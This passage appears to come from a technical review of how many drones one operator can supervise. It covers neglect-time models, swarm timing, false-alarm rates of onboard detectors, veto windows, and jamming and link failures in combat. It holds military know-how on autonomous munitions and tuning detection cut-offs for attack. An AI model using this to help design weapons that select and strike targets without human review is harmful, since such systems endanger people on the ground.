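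The older formula has no such upper limit. If the analyst enters the 90 seconds that the operator leaves between visits, it gives 90 / 10 + 1, or 10 drones, although an operator can supervise no more than seven if the drones can work alone for only 60 seconds. Entering the time that a drone can actually work alone can also give too high a result, because the formula then assumes that the operator will use all of that time. Perkins blames the older models' overestimates on this mixing of robot capability with human behaviour.

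In three successive experiments, Perkins found that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly more accurately than the older ones. Fan-out depended on how well people's attention matched what the robots could do, not on the robots' autonomy alone. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test domain with less predictable surroundings and robot behaviour. When the researchers corrected the models for measurement error, only the new one remained bounded.

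To use this distinction, an analyst has to find out what the operator believes. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulators based on escape rooms, in which a player directs a team of robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first, the player gives each robot instructions and estimates how long it will work alone. The player then cannot watch the robot and sees only a projected path and a countdown timer, both based on the estimate. The robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, so the software can calculate how long each one can actually work alone.

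The second version has walls, other traffic and robots that can carry out a queue of tasks. If the player interrupts a robot, the software adds the time the robot has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned route. The sum estimates how long the robot could have worked if left alone, though it will be wrong if traffic would have forced a detour.

The countdown timers remind players when to return, which may make their behaviour follow their estimates more closely than in ordinary use. Drone operators rarely state an estimate, so a trial could instead record how long they leave a drone alone when nothing prompts them to return, and compare this with how long similar drones last without help.

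**Too little trust and too much.** Perkins and colleagues relate the loss of fan-out to the difference between the operator's estimate of a robot's ability and its actual ability. An operator who trusts the robot too little returns too early, and one who trusts it too much returns too late. But the simulators count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot that has finished its task and stopped lowers the count, while one that keeps moving but does the wrong thing does not. An operator who trusts a drone to follow the right vehicle when it is following the wrong one could therefore have a high measured fan-out. The model covers the time lost through excessive trust, but not the mistakes that go unnoticed because of it.

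The calculation can also account for distrust as extra interaction time. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes a measure that adds *indirect interaction time* to the time spent giving commands, because a person who distrusts a robot keeps watching it after telling it to work alone. If the operator in the example watches each drone for 10 seconds after redirecting it, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and neglect time falls to 50 seconds. The maximum then falls from seven drones to 50 / 20 + 1, or 3.5.

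*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to contradict the finding that older models overestimate. In its simulations, the maximum team size was always equal to or higher than fan-out. The two results may measure different things. When requests arrive at irregular intervals, an operator with seven drones has idle moments that extra drones could fill, so a larger team may get more done even though some of its drones are always waiting. Perkins and colleagues count active robots, and that number can be below the maximum team size for the same team.

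### When the drones have to work together

The assumption of independent tasks fails when, for example, two drones film a building from opposite sides and moving one means moving the other.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect tolerance model to cover such tasks. They divided a robot's neglect time into *occupied time* (OT), which the operator spends on other robots to keep them in step with the first, and free time. The share of neglect time lost in this way is the coordination demand:

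coordination demand = OT / NT

Coordination demand is 0 for independent robots and 1 when coordination leaves the operator no free time. Suppose the operator redirects drone A, which can then work alone for 60 seconds, but has to spend 15 of those seconds repositioning drone B to match. The coordination demand is 15/60, or 0.25. The remaining 45 seconds are enough to direct four unrelated drones at 10 seconds each, so the operator can supervise six drones in all, one fewer than if A and B were independent.

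In the first experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box down a hallway. When they steered the robots by hand, none of them could do any of the secondary matching task, and coordination demand was 1. Placing waypoints instead let both robots move at once, which left some free time. Replacing one robot with a less capable model significantly increased the coordination demand of the other, because uneven pushes turned the box and needed correcting.

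One participant's coordination demand fell from 0.17 to 0.11 with the mismatched robots. The researchers attributed this to the participant changing strategy and settling for an adequate result. A low coordination demand can therefore mean the operator has stopped coordinating properly.

The second experiment was a search for victims in a damaged building, with 19 participants and six robots. Three *explorers* had laser scanners and built a map, and three *inspectors* carried cameras. A participant could mark a victim only in an area that an explorer had mapped. Each person did three 15-minute sessions: one with a 20-metre scanner range, one with a 5-metre range, and one with a 5-metre range in which each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

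Participants found significantly more victims with the longer range than with the shorter, but the explorers' coordination demand was also higher because each new stretch of map gave the inspectors more ground to search. With the longer range, participants controlled inspectors 2.3 times as often as explorers, compared with 1.9 times with the shorter range. The researchers therefore suggested that a team might need about two inspectors for each explorer.

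Automatic following significantly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent controlling robots. People also found slightly more victims than when they coordinated the short-range robots themselves, but the difference was only marginally significant. This is a reason for a drone unit to automate coordination within pairs before trying to make each drone more independent.

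Coordination demand did not predict how many victims a person found. In one typical session it was only 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, partly because the participant ignored some of the six robots. The measure is useful for finding out how an operator spends time, but interpreting it also requires the task results and a record of which robots received attention.

According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but faster when the operator must coordinate them closely. Doubling a team from four drones to eight raises the number of pairs from six to 28. Few missions require coordinating every pair, but coordinating even a fraction of the extra pairs could use up the time saved by better autonomy.

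### One command for many drones

A group command avoids some of this growth. If the operator can mark an area and tell five drones to search it, the interaction may take about as long as it would for one drone. If each group has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the operator can supervise at most seven groups, or 35 drones.

This works only for tasks the group can handle together. Suppose each of the 35 drones also has its own problem every ten minutes that takes the operator 10 seconds to fix. These problems would occupy the operator for 35 seconds of every minute, or 58 percent of the time. The group commands would already fill the minute, so the operator could not do both. Anyone making a claim based on group commands needs to state who or what deals with individual faults, or how many drones the unit is prepared to lose.

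In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants guided a swarm of 25 simulated agents into a pen. They got an average of 20 agents into the pen with a shepherding-based interface but only 10 with teleoperation, so the method of control made a large difference. This result does not establish a fan-out of 20 or 25, because the score counts agents that reached the pen and doesn't measure whether the participant could have picked out one agent and changed what it was doing.

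Perkins's dissertation extends the 2025 fan-out model to group commands. It finds that they are necessary for supervising large numbers of robots but measurably reduce *observability* and *directability*, the operator's ability to see what an individual robot is doing and to change it. The loss of observability depends partly on display design. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) notes that traditional displays show every member of a group, which can overload the operator as the group grows. A display that shows only the group's outline and progress reduces this burden but can also hide a single drone that has strayed.

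Directability falls when the smallest unit the operator can command is a group. To stop one drone, the operator may have to either identify it, separate it from the others and give it a new instruction, or halt all five drones in the group. An estimate for such a system should therefore include two interaction times, one for commanding a group and one for finding and redirecting a single drone within it. If redirecting a single drone takes longer than the time available, the operator is effectively supervising seven groups rather than 35 individual drones.

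### Letting a swarm settle

Some groups also need time to respond to a command before the operator gives another. *Neglect benevolence* means that a swarm performs better when the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied this with 21 people and 40 simulated robots. The operator gave the whole swarm a heading, and the robots responded in stages:

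1. Each robot turned to the heading, but large errors in the robots' sense of direction meant that they set off in widely different directions.
2. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its intended heading with those of its neighbours within 4 metres.
3. After several rounds, robots that were still connected to one another moved in the same direction.

A new heading command reintroduced the errors and restarted the process. Operators could also issue a command that made robots spread out if too close together and move closer if too far apart. Issuing this command too soon or too often interfered with the averaging.

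Each person had to find 40 targets in an area 100 metres square, and a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. They did this with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands issued | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
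| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how closely linked the robots are, and is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups. With a delay, people waited to see what each command did before giving the next, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues see this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

But people found fewer targets with the delay, and the predictive display only brought the number back close to its original level. Waiting improved the swarm's cohesion but not the search results. Operators who let the headings settle found about as many targets as those who used the spacing command early and often to cover more ground. The best waiting time therefore depends on whether the mission needs an accurate direction or a tight formation.

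Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved mathematically that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time for a command. They suggest that software could advise the operator when to act, since people have limited ability to judge the timing. In a later experiment, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how close the swarm was to agreement could help. For real swarms, where the exact mathematics may not apply, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating the effect from the time since the last command, the swarm's cohesion and the accuracy of its direction.

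Neglect benevolence makes neglect time harder to measure. The usual neglect curve starts high and declines, but a swarm's performance may start low, rise as the robots settle, and decline later. If it starts below the performance threshold, the standard definition gives a neglect time of zero, even though the operator's best choice is to do nothing. An analyst should record both the earliest and the latest time at which it is useful for the operator to return to the swarm.

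Suppose a group needs 20 seconds to settle and stays on course for 90 seconds. An operator with several groups can spend those 20 seconds commanding two others, so waiting wastes no time. An operator with only one group has nothing else to do and may intervene too soon. This operator resembles the distrustful one in the earlier example, but here the early command also disrupts robots that were about to settle.

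### Adding a second operator

A unit can also share the drones between two people. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 16 teams of two. All looked for simulated explosives for up to 75 minutes, and the analysis covers the first 20 minutes. Some had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The others also had eight outdoor mine-clearing robots, which needed less attention.

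In the bombs-only version, a person working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, compared with 2.19 per person in teams of two. Fan-out per person was therefore 37 percent lower in teams, although each team kept more robots active in total than one person did.

| Result after 20 minutes | One operator | Two operators, per person | Two operators, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bombs-only version | 5 | 3.56 | 7.12 |
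| Mines found, version with both | 28 | 15.25 | 30.5 |

Adding a second person raised the total by about two bombs in one version and two or three mines in the other. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in bombs to task saturation, since there were only five buildings to search. For the mines they propose *task diffusion*, in which a job becomes harder and less useful as it goes on. Most of the mines were near the entrances to buildings, where they were easy to find and blocked the way in. Once these were gone, only scattered, less important mines remained.

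Whetten and colleagues conclude that lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. The difference in bombs found per person was not statistically significant, but only eight people did that version alone, so a real decline could easily have gone undetected. The workload results are clearer. In the version with both tasks, team members answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. When noticing mistakes is more important than keeping every drone busy, that spare attention may matter more than finding extra bombs.

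Teams also found more mines the more one member concentrated on the mine-clearing robots, with a correlation of 0.89. The member who found more mines averaged 26.13, and their partner averaged 4.38. Specialising in the bomb robots had no such relationship with the number of bombs found. Nobody assigned the roles, so more capable teams may have been more likely to divide the work, but the result is a good reason to test specialised roles in mixed drone teams.

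The researchers then simulated how operators' spare time affects performance. In their model, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator deals with it and falls while it is alone. An operator with spare time can return before performance falls to the threshold, which keeps it in the upper part of its range. Total performance was highest when operators left half their capacity unused, even though fan-out counts these early returns as wasted effort. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one fully occupied operator with ten, even after the model deducted 20 percent for communication.

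Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 percent figure depends on the values chosen for the model, so it should not become another staffing rule. A fixed deduction for communication is also a simplification. *Direct and Indirect Communication* (2021) lists poor cooperation, unequal workloads and uneven awareness among the problems of supervising robots in a team. Two people may each assume that the other is watching a drone, which then waits unnoticed even though both have time to attend to it.

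## Applying the models to drones that detect targets onboard

When an operator searches by watching live video, a drone's neglect time is close to zero. The aircraft may hold its route for an hour without help, but nobody is searching its video while the operator looks at something else. One operator can therefore supervise only about one drone, however good the autopilot is.

A drone that detects targets onboard can search without anyone watching its video. The drone needs attention only when it raises an alert, so neglect time becomes the average time between alerts, and interaction time becomes the time the operator takes to check one.

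Suppose each drone searches for an average of 300 seconds before it raises an alert, then hovers until the operator has checked the alert. Checking takes 20 seconds. The ceiling is 300 / 20 + 1, or 16 drones. The 70 percent rule allows 12, because the queue model gives a utilisation of 69 percent with 12 drones and 74 percent with 13. Even with 12, alerts wait an average of 28 seconds before the operator starts checking them. Perkins and colleagues found that the standard formulas overestimate fan-out, so 16 is only an upper bound.

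Both times are illustrative. In one of Nehme's experiments, people averaged 27.6 seconds per search task, and a check that long would lower the ceiling to 11. An operator who has to fly the drone closer for a better look will take even longer.

The drone's ability to hover also matters, because a fixed-wing drone flies on after raising an alert and may raise another before the operator has dealt with the first. Sixteen such drones, each raising an alert every 300 seconds, would create 320 seconds of checking every 300 seconds, so the backlog would keep growing. One operator can therefore supervise at most 15 drones that fly on, or 10 under the 70 percent rule.

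### Estimating the alert rate

An analyst who cannot measure the alert rate in a trial can estimate it from the ground the drone covers and what is on it. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, worked out the probabilities for a munition that attacks the first object its sensor reports as a target. A drone that raises an alert instead of attacking would make reports at the same rate:

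alert rate = w × v × (β × P_target + α × P_false)

Here w is the width of the strip the sensor covers and v is the drone's speed, so w × v is the area searched per hour. β is the number of targets per square kilometre, and P_target is the share of them that the detector reports. α is the number of objects per square kilometre that resemble targets, and P_false is the share of those that the detector reports as targets.

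The following illustrative values produce roughly the alert rate in the example:

1. The drone searches a strip 100 metres wide at 40 kilometres per hour, which covers 4 square kilometres an hour.
2. There is one target per square kilometre. The drone passes four an hour and reports 90 percent of them, giving 3.6 correct alerts.
3. There are 25 look-alikes per square kilometre. The drone passes 100 an hour and mistakes 8.3 percent of them for targets, giving 8.3 false alerts.
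4. The total is 11.9 alerts an hour, or about one every 300 seconds.

Although the detector ignores nearly 92 percent of the look-alikes, seven in ten of these alerts are false because look-alikes far outnumber targets.

A higher fan-out may not mean a faster search. In the formula, halving the drones' speed doubles the time between alerts and raises the ceiling from 16 drones to 31, but 31 slow drones cover about the same ground as 16 fast ones. An operator who takes 20 seconds per check can handle at most 180 alerts an hour. At about three alerts per square kilometre, that limits the search to roughly 60 square kilometres an hour, whatever the number of drones. To search faster with one operator, a unit needs fewer alerts per square kilometre or shorter checks.

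### Using published false-alarm figures

Developers usually report false detections per image, which are not the same as alerts. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on photographs from mountain search exercises. The system still made 0.64 false detections per frame when a larger model on the ground rechecked the most promising parts of each image. At two frames per second, that is about 77 a minute for each drone. If an operator spent 20 seconds checking each one, a minute of one drone's flight would take about 26 minutes to review.

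An operator would see fewer than 77 separate alerts, because the same rock can cause a false detection in frame after frame. Software has to combine these detections before anyone can estimate a neglect time. In the simulated missions in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), each drone examined a frame every 16 metres, and each frame showed about 170 metres of ground. A fixed object could therefore appear in about ten frames in a row.

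Those missions used between one and five drones to look for incidents such as house fires and oil spills. The operator would have received a median of 37 frames per mission. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take about 12 minutes, but the average flight lasted only six to eight minutes. The median share of reported frames that actually showed the incident ranged from 57 to 95 percent, depending on the type of incident. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest grouping neighbouring frames into a single report.

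Grouping detections can remove most false ones and still leave too many. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a system that locks on to a person only after three consecutive consistent detections, then checks whether the object moves like a human. The system was tested at a low confidence cut-off on about two minutes of video without people. At its usual rate, the detector would have made about 1,300 false detections in that time, but the system locked on to only 24 objects. That is still about 720 an hour, or one every five seconds, enough to overwhelm an operator with a single drone. The test was short and deliberately hard, and many of the false locks came from one video of swaying vegetation. In the system's intended use, the operator picks the person to follow, so these false locks would not arise.

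A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its alert rate. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that detectors that look for objects described in words can have similar accuracy but produce very different numbers of false alarms. In images that contained no people, one of them, GLIP, made about 21 false detections per image at a cut-off of 0.25.

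Alert rates measured in one place may also be wrong for another. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's cut-off to allow a certain number of false detections per frame at one location, then tested it at others. The detector produced 1.7 times the target number in one run and up to 3.4 times in an earlier one. If false alerts in the example rose by the same factors, the ceiling would fall from 16 drones to 11 or 6.

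Much lower rates are possible under narrow conditions. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone that combined thermal images taken along its path to detect people under forest canopy. It found 38 of 42 people in field experiments, with one false alert. But it flew at about one metre per second and covered only about six hectares in eight flights. A drone like this could have a very long neglect time, but a unit would need many of them to search a large area quickly.

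### Counting false alarms in fan-out

The basic model leaves out false alarms, meaning unnecessary requests for the operator's help. Researchers in Singapore addressed this in several papers. *False Alarm Demand* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) introduced a measure of how false alarms affect a team's performance. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) then redefined fan-out to include the extra demands that false alarms make on the operator. In experiments with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case.

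Their false alarms came from faulty interactions between people and robots, not from a target detector, but the same reasoning applies. If an analyst counted only the 3.6 correct alerts an hour, the neglect time would be 1,000 seconds per drone and the ceiling would be 51 drones. Including the false alerts lowers the ceiling to 16.

The correction is needed only if the neglect time leaves out false alerts. The 300 seconds in the example already includes them, so applying the correction would count them twice. Neither version accounts for targets the drone misses, because a missed target does not lead to an interaction.

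### Raising the confidence cut-off

Raising the detector's cut-off reduces false alerts, but the detector then reports fewer real targets too. Kish and colleagues model this trade-off with a curve that links the two rates:

P_false = P_target / (c − (c − 1) × P_target)

The value c describes the quality of the detector, and a higher value means fewer mistakes. Kish and colleagues use 100 in their examples. Applying the same value to the example gives these results:

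| Targets reported | Look-alikes reported | Time between alerts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.0% | 182 seconds | 10 drones |
| 90% | 8.3% | 304 seconds | 16 drones |
| 80% | 3.8% | 511 seconds | 26 drones |
| 70% | 2.3% | 709 seconds | 36 drones |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1,204 seconds | 61 drones |

Raising the cut-off increases the ceiling from 16 drones to 61, but it also increases the share of targets missed from 10 to 50 percent. Fan-out does not account for missed targets, so the fan-out figures alone would make this look like a large improvement.

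Measurements from real detectors follow the same pattern but can be hard to compare. At new locations, the stricter of two YOLO11n settings produced 0.87 false detections per frame and found 45.1 percent of the people. The looser setting produced 1.68 and found 53.1 percent. Jafari and colleagues report that their detector's false detections fell from 0.338 per frame at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.012 at 0.5, and to none at 0.7. These figures come from video without people, so they don't show how many more people the detector would miss at a higher cut-off.

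A higher cut-off can still be the right choice when the operator cannot keep up. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one person supervised six simulated search drones and had to approve each suspected target. The researchers used recordings of eight operators to simulate changing the cut-offs halfway through the mission. In these simulations, five operators found the most targets when the cut-offs were raised, and the other three did so when they were left unchanged.

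These were simulations of operator behavior, not trials of the change. Still, the result makes sense, because an alert doesn't help find anyone if the operator never gets to it, and a drone that stops to wait covers no ground. A larger team with a stricter detector may also find more targets in an hour, if every drone has unsearched ground to cover. This combination is a worse choice if the unit has to be confident that a particular area is clear.

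### Four ways to review what the drones find

The maximum number of drones one operator can supervise can vary widely with how the operator reviews detections, even when the drones are the same. The table compares four arrangements using the values in the example. It optimistically assumes that an operator who checks an alert always judges it correctly.

| Arrangement | Ceiling | When the operator is busy | False alerts acted on per hour, 12 drones |
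|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | About 1 | Targets pass unseen | No alerts |
| Approval of every alert | 16 | The drone waits | 0 |
| 30-second veto window | None | The drone acts unchecked | About 32 |
| No review | None | The drone acts unchecked | About 99 |

People can watch several live videos at once, but they miss a lot. In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues had 30 people look for victims using 12 simulated ground robots that drove themselves. With live video, people found an average of 9.03 victims and missed 8.67, nearly half of those who appeared on screen. The experiment also tested a queue of still images, which software selected by how likely they were to show a victim and how much new ground they covered. People using the queue found about as many victims (8.73) and missed significantly fewer (7.17).

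For half the participants, the software also drew a box around each possible victim in the queued images. This group marked 52.9 percent more false victims than the group without boxes and reported a higher workload, though it did not miss more real victims. Some of the false marks were repeats, because images of victims that participants had already marked kept returning to the queue. Even so, the result suggests that highlighting a detection does not necessarily make it quicker or easier to check.

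**Approval of every alert.** In Barr and colleagues' system, a drone with high confidence in a detection stopped and waited for the operator. With lower confidence, it scanned the area around the object and sent an alert with a time limit, and it dismissed the detection if the scan did not raise its confidence. The time-limited alert keeps the drone working when the operator is busy, but the drone may dismiss a real target. In an early trial with only six drones, operators felt under pressure to answer alerts and often missed messages from the software meant to advise them.

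Several operators can also share the alerts. *Scalable target detection for large robot teams* (Wang, Kolling and colleagues, 2011) suggests a "call center" that distributes images from many robots among several people. Three operators sharing 36 drones have the same average workload as three with 12 each, but an alert waits only when all three are busy.

**Veto window.** With a 30-second veto window, no drone waits for the operator, so a fan-out measure that counts working drones has no upper limit. The operator can still check only a limited number of announcements. If each check takes 20 seconds, the operator has to start within 10 seconds of the announcement to finish before the window closes.

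Suppose the 12 drones make announcements at random times, and the operator skips any that they cannot finish checking in time. The operator will then check about 68 percent of the announcements, and the drones will act on the rest without review. The operator is busy only 54 percent of the time, because many announcements expire while the operator is checking another. The 70 percent rule would allow the unit to increase the team to 18 drones, but 43 percent of announcements would then go unchecked. With a veto window, utilisation is a poor measure of whether the operator has control, and the share of announcements checked before the deadline is a better one.

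If the operator checks nothing, interaction time is zero and the formula gives an unlimited fan-out. Kish and colleagues studied a munition that works this way. In one of their examples, it searches for a single target in an area where it could pass about 25 look-alikes. When its cut-off for identifying a target is set to give the best chance of attacking the real one, it attacks the target 54 percent of the time and a look-alike 32 percent of the time. A stricter cut-off that limits false attacks to 20 percent reduces the chance of attacking the target to 48 percent.

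### What the performance threshold measures

The model's estimates can differ this much because they depend on what the analyst counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich let the analyst choose measures based on time, errors or the amount of ground covered. For drones that detect targets onboard, this choice can affect the estimate more than either neglect time or interaction time.

If the threshold is ground covered per hour, removing review can only help, because drones never have to stop. If the unit instead allows at most one wrong identification to be acted on per hour across the whole team, it cannot use even one drone without review, since each makes about eight false identifications an hour. With the veto window, two drones would reach that limit. With approval of every alert, an operator who makes no mistakes can still supervise up to 16 drones.

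A claim that one person can supervise 50 drones that detect targets onboard may therefore be correct if performance is measured by ground covered, but badly wrong if it is measured by mistakes prevented. The claim means little unless it specifies the performance measure and the type of review.

### Targets that raise no alert

Even a threshold based on wrong identifications does not account for targets that the drones miss. The model counts only the attention a drone requests, and a drone requests none for a target it fails to detect. In the example, a team of 12 drones passes 48 targets an hour and misses about five of them. If the team missed more, the model's ceiling on team size would be slightly higher.

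In poor conditions this can make a failing detector look easy to supervise. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of person detector under simulated disaster conditions and found that low light reduced the share of people detected to zero for all three, with similar results on real night-time drone images. If the drones in the example stopped detecting targets but raised the same number of false alerts, the time between alerts would rise to 436 seconds and the ceiling would rise from 16 to 22 drones. If the false alerts stopped too, the formula would set no limit on the number of drones.

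Misses also happen in daylight. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person keeping still in ordinary clothes, in the open, beside a tree and partly under branches, from heights of 60 to 117 metres. The person was among YOLO11n's 16 most promising detections in at most 7.5 percent of the samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, the figure reached 100 percent at some heights. The trial was small and several conditions changed together, but it shows how much a miss rate can depend on who the drone is looking for. In Sautenkov and colleagues' simulation, drones failed to locate the incident in 11 of 255 missions. In six of these, a drone flew over the incident without reporting it, and in the other five, the planning software never sent a drone near it.

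An operator who receives no alerts cannot tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working. One remedy is to regularly watch video that the drones have not flagged. If the operator watches 20 seconds from each drone every ten minutes, this adds six interactions an hour to the 12 alerts, so each drone needs attention every 200 seconds and the ceiling falls from 16 to 11 drones.

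This sample covers only about 3 percent of the video, so it would catch few individual misses. It could still reveal that a camera was too dark or that a detector was failing to detect people in plain view. To estimate the miss rate, a unit could place people or objects at known positions, in the light, clothing and terrain it expects on the mission, then fly the drones over them and count how many of them trigger an alert.

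## Where the assumptions fail in combat

The estimates for the 12-drone team assume that alerts arrive at a steady average rate, that the link always works, and that the operator is rested and has no other tasks. They also assume that one drone's alerts are unrelated to another's and that nobody on the ground is trying to fool the detector. In combat, several of these assumptions can fail within the same minute.

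### Steady demand

A drone that raises ten alerts in ten minutes and two in the next 50 averages one every five minutes, the same as a drone that raises alerts at regular five-minute intervals. The formula uses only the average, so it gives a ceiling of 16 drones in both cases. *FleetScape* also worked from average event rates, which suits building inspections, where battery charging determines much of the schedule.

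Suppose instead that all 12 drones reach a busy area together and each raises an alert every 60 seconds. A check still takes 20 seconds, so the ceiling falls to 60 / 20 + 1, or 4 drones. What happens to the team of 12 depends on what each drone does after raising an alert:

- *The drones keep searching.* Twelve alerts arrive each minute, the operator checks three, and the backlog grows by nine. After ten minutes it stands at 90. If the alert rate then returned to normal, 2.4 new alerts would still arrive each minute, and the operator would need two and a half hours to clear the backlog.
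- *Each drone pauses until the operator answers.* The queue can't grow longer than the team, but the mean wait is about 160 seconds. On average, three drones are searching, the operator is checking an alert from a fourth, and the other eight are waiting.

With a veto window, the drones no longer wait for the operator, but the operator still can't check every announcement. The operator can check at most three of the 12 announcements each minute, and the drones act on the other nine. If seven in ten alerts are still false, about six of those nine are wrong identifications.

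A sudden increase in alerts may also make the operator less accurate. In their second study, which had 18 participants, Hunt and colleagues changed the size of a simulated swarm by up to 16 drones between clips. Participants were less accurate at the missing-drone task when the swarm grew by eight or more than when its size stayed the same. Several described large increases as disorienting or said they felt panicked. This evidence is indirect because the study varied the number of drones, not the number of alerts.

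Distance can spread out a burst. Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, reports an interview with Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces. Pavlenko said that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but that after 200 kilometres they do not arrive together, which gives defenders time to react. A unit could deliberately stagger its drones so that they reach busy areas at different times. It could also hold some outside, as a few operators did with their spare vehicles in the maze experiments. Neither measure helps much if the busy area is the only place worth searching.

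Software can also help the operator choose what to do first. Barr and colleagues built an agent that suggested which alert to handle next and when to change the detector's cut-offs. With its advice, people supervising six simulated drones found 20 percent more targets and searched 26 percent more of the area, and their workload ratings hardly changed. But ranking alerts does not give the operator more time to check them. In the burst above, the operator still checks three alerts a minute and leaves the nine that the software ranks lowest.

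A unit that expects bursts of alerts should base its plans on the maximum number of drones one operator can supervise during the busiest period it has to get through, unless it has decided in advance which alerts it can ignore.

### Independent drones

When three drones fly over the same truck, the operator may receive three alerts and spend 60 seconds on one target. The alerts also arrive close together, so waits are longer than the queue model predicts. Fan-out based on the number of working drones overstates the team's value in this case because all three drones count as productive.

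Search patterns affect how often this happens. *SKYSURF* (2026) simulated gliders coordinated for long surveillance flights. Sweeping back and forth produced many repeat sightings and a low rate of new ones, while assigning the aircraft to different areas increased the chance of seeing more targets.

The usual remedy, merging alerts that refer to the same object, works well when the objects stay still and the drone knows its position. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) merged solar-panel fault detections that lay about a metre apart. The rate of duplicate false alarms fell from 0.22 to 0.07 on one set of images and from 0.17 to 0.05 on another.

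Software may have to match vehicles by appearance as well as position, because vehicles move and jamming can make a drone's estimate of its own position unreliable. In *CARNet*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods of matching vehicles seen by two drones from different angles. Their own method scored best on their overall measure. About 57 percent of its matches were correct, and it found about 49 percent of the true matches.

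Suppose two drones report the same 100 vehicles. At those rates, the software correctly merges 49 pairs and leaves 51 duplicates, so it saves the operator about a quarter of the 200 checks. It also makes about 38 wrong merges. A wrong merge can do more harm than a duplicate, since an operator who dismisses an alert as a farm vehicle may also dismiss a different vehicle merged into the same alert.

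The test images showed dense traffic with many similar vehicles, and an isolated truck on an open road should be easier to match. Designers can also merge only the most certain matches, or group likely duplicates on the screen and let the operator compare them. Merging justifies raising a fan-out estimate, but only by the share of checks it saves in realistic scenes.

Drones that depend on the same service can all stop at once. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units use for communications and some drone operations, failed worldwide in July 2025. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that the service was down along the entire front for about two and a half hours. Crews flew combat missions without a video feed, and one drone commander's unit postponed several operations.

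The following month, another outage stopped two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests the previous April, Starlink had also struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. A link can therefore limit an operator to fewer vehicles than their attention would allow.

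At the normal alert rate, the average wait for the 12-drone team was 28 seconds. If a shared fault stops all 12 together and each takes 20 seconds to restart, the average wait is 110 seconds and the last drone waits 220. Two independent links would reduce the number of drones that stop together, but would also give the operator a second system to manage.

### A working link

The models assume that the operator can return to a drone when its neglect time is up. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot help the drone until the link is restored.

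If a jammer cuts the link to the 12 drones for ten minutes, about ten of them will be hovering with an unanswered alert when the link returns. The operator then receives all of these alerts at once, and the last one waits another three minutes for a response.

Jamming can also affect many drones at once. Russia has built a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant to disrupt Starlink. In theory, any Starlink-equipped drone within its range would lose its remote operator and might crash (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Russian forces reportedly placed these jammers along supply routes where Ukrainian drones were most numerous. The jammers are easy to find because they need so much power. *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine had identified ten at the front and destroyed two.

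What a drone does when it loses its link matters more to the estimate than how long the link is down. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Rule when the link fails | What the drone can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back to the last good signal | Reconnect | A jammer can keep it away from its task |
| Continue searching but hold fire | Cover ground and record what it finds | Jamming prevents attacks and delays reports |
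| Finish an attack the operator has ordered | Strike one chosen target | The operator cannot cancel |
| Choose and attack targets alone | Search and strike | Nobody can stop a wrong identification |

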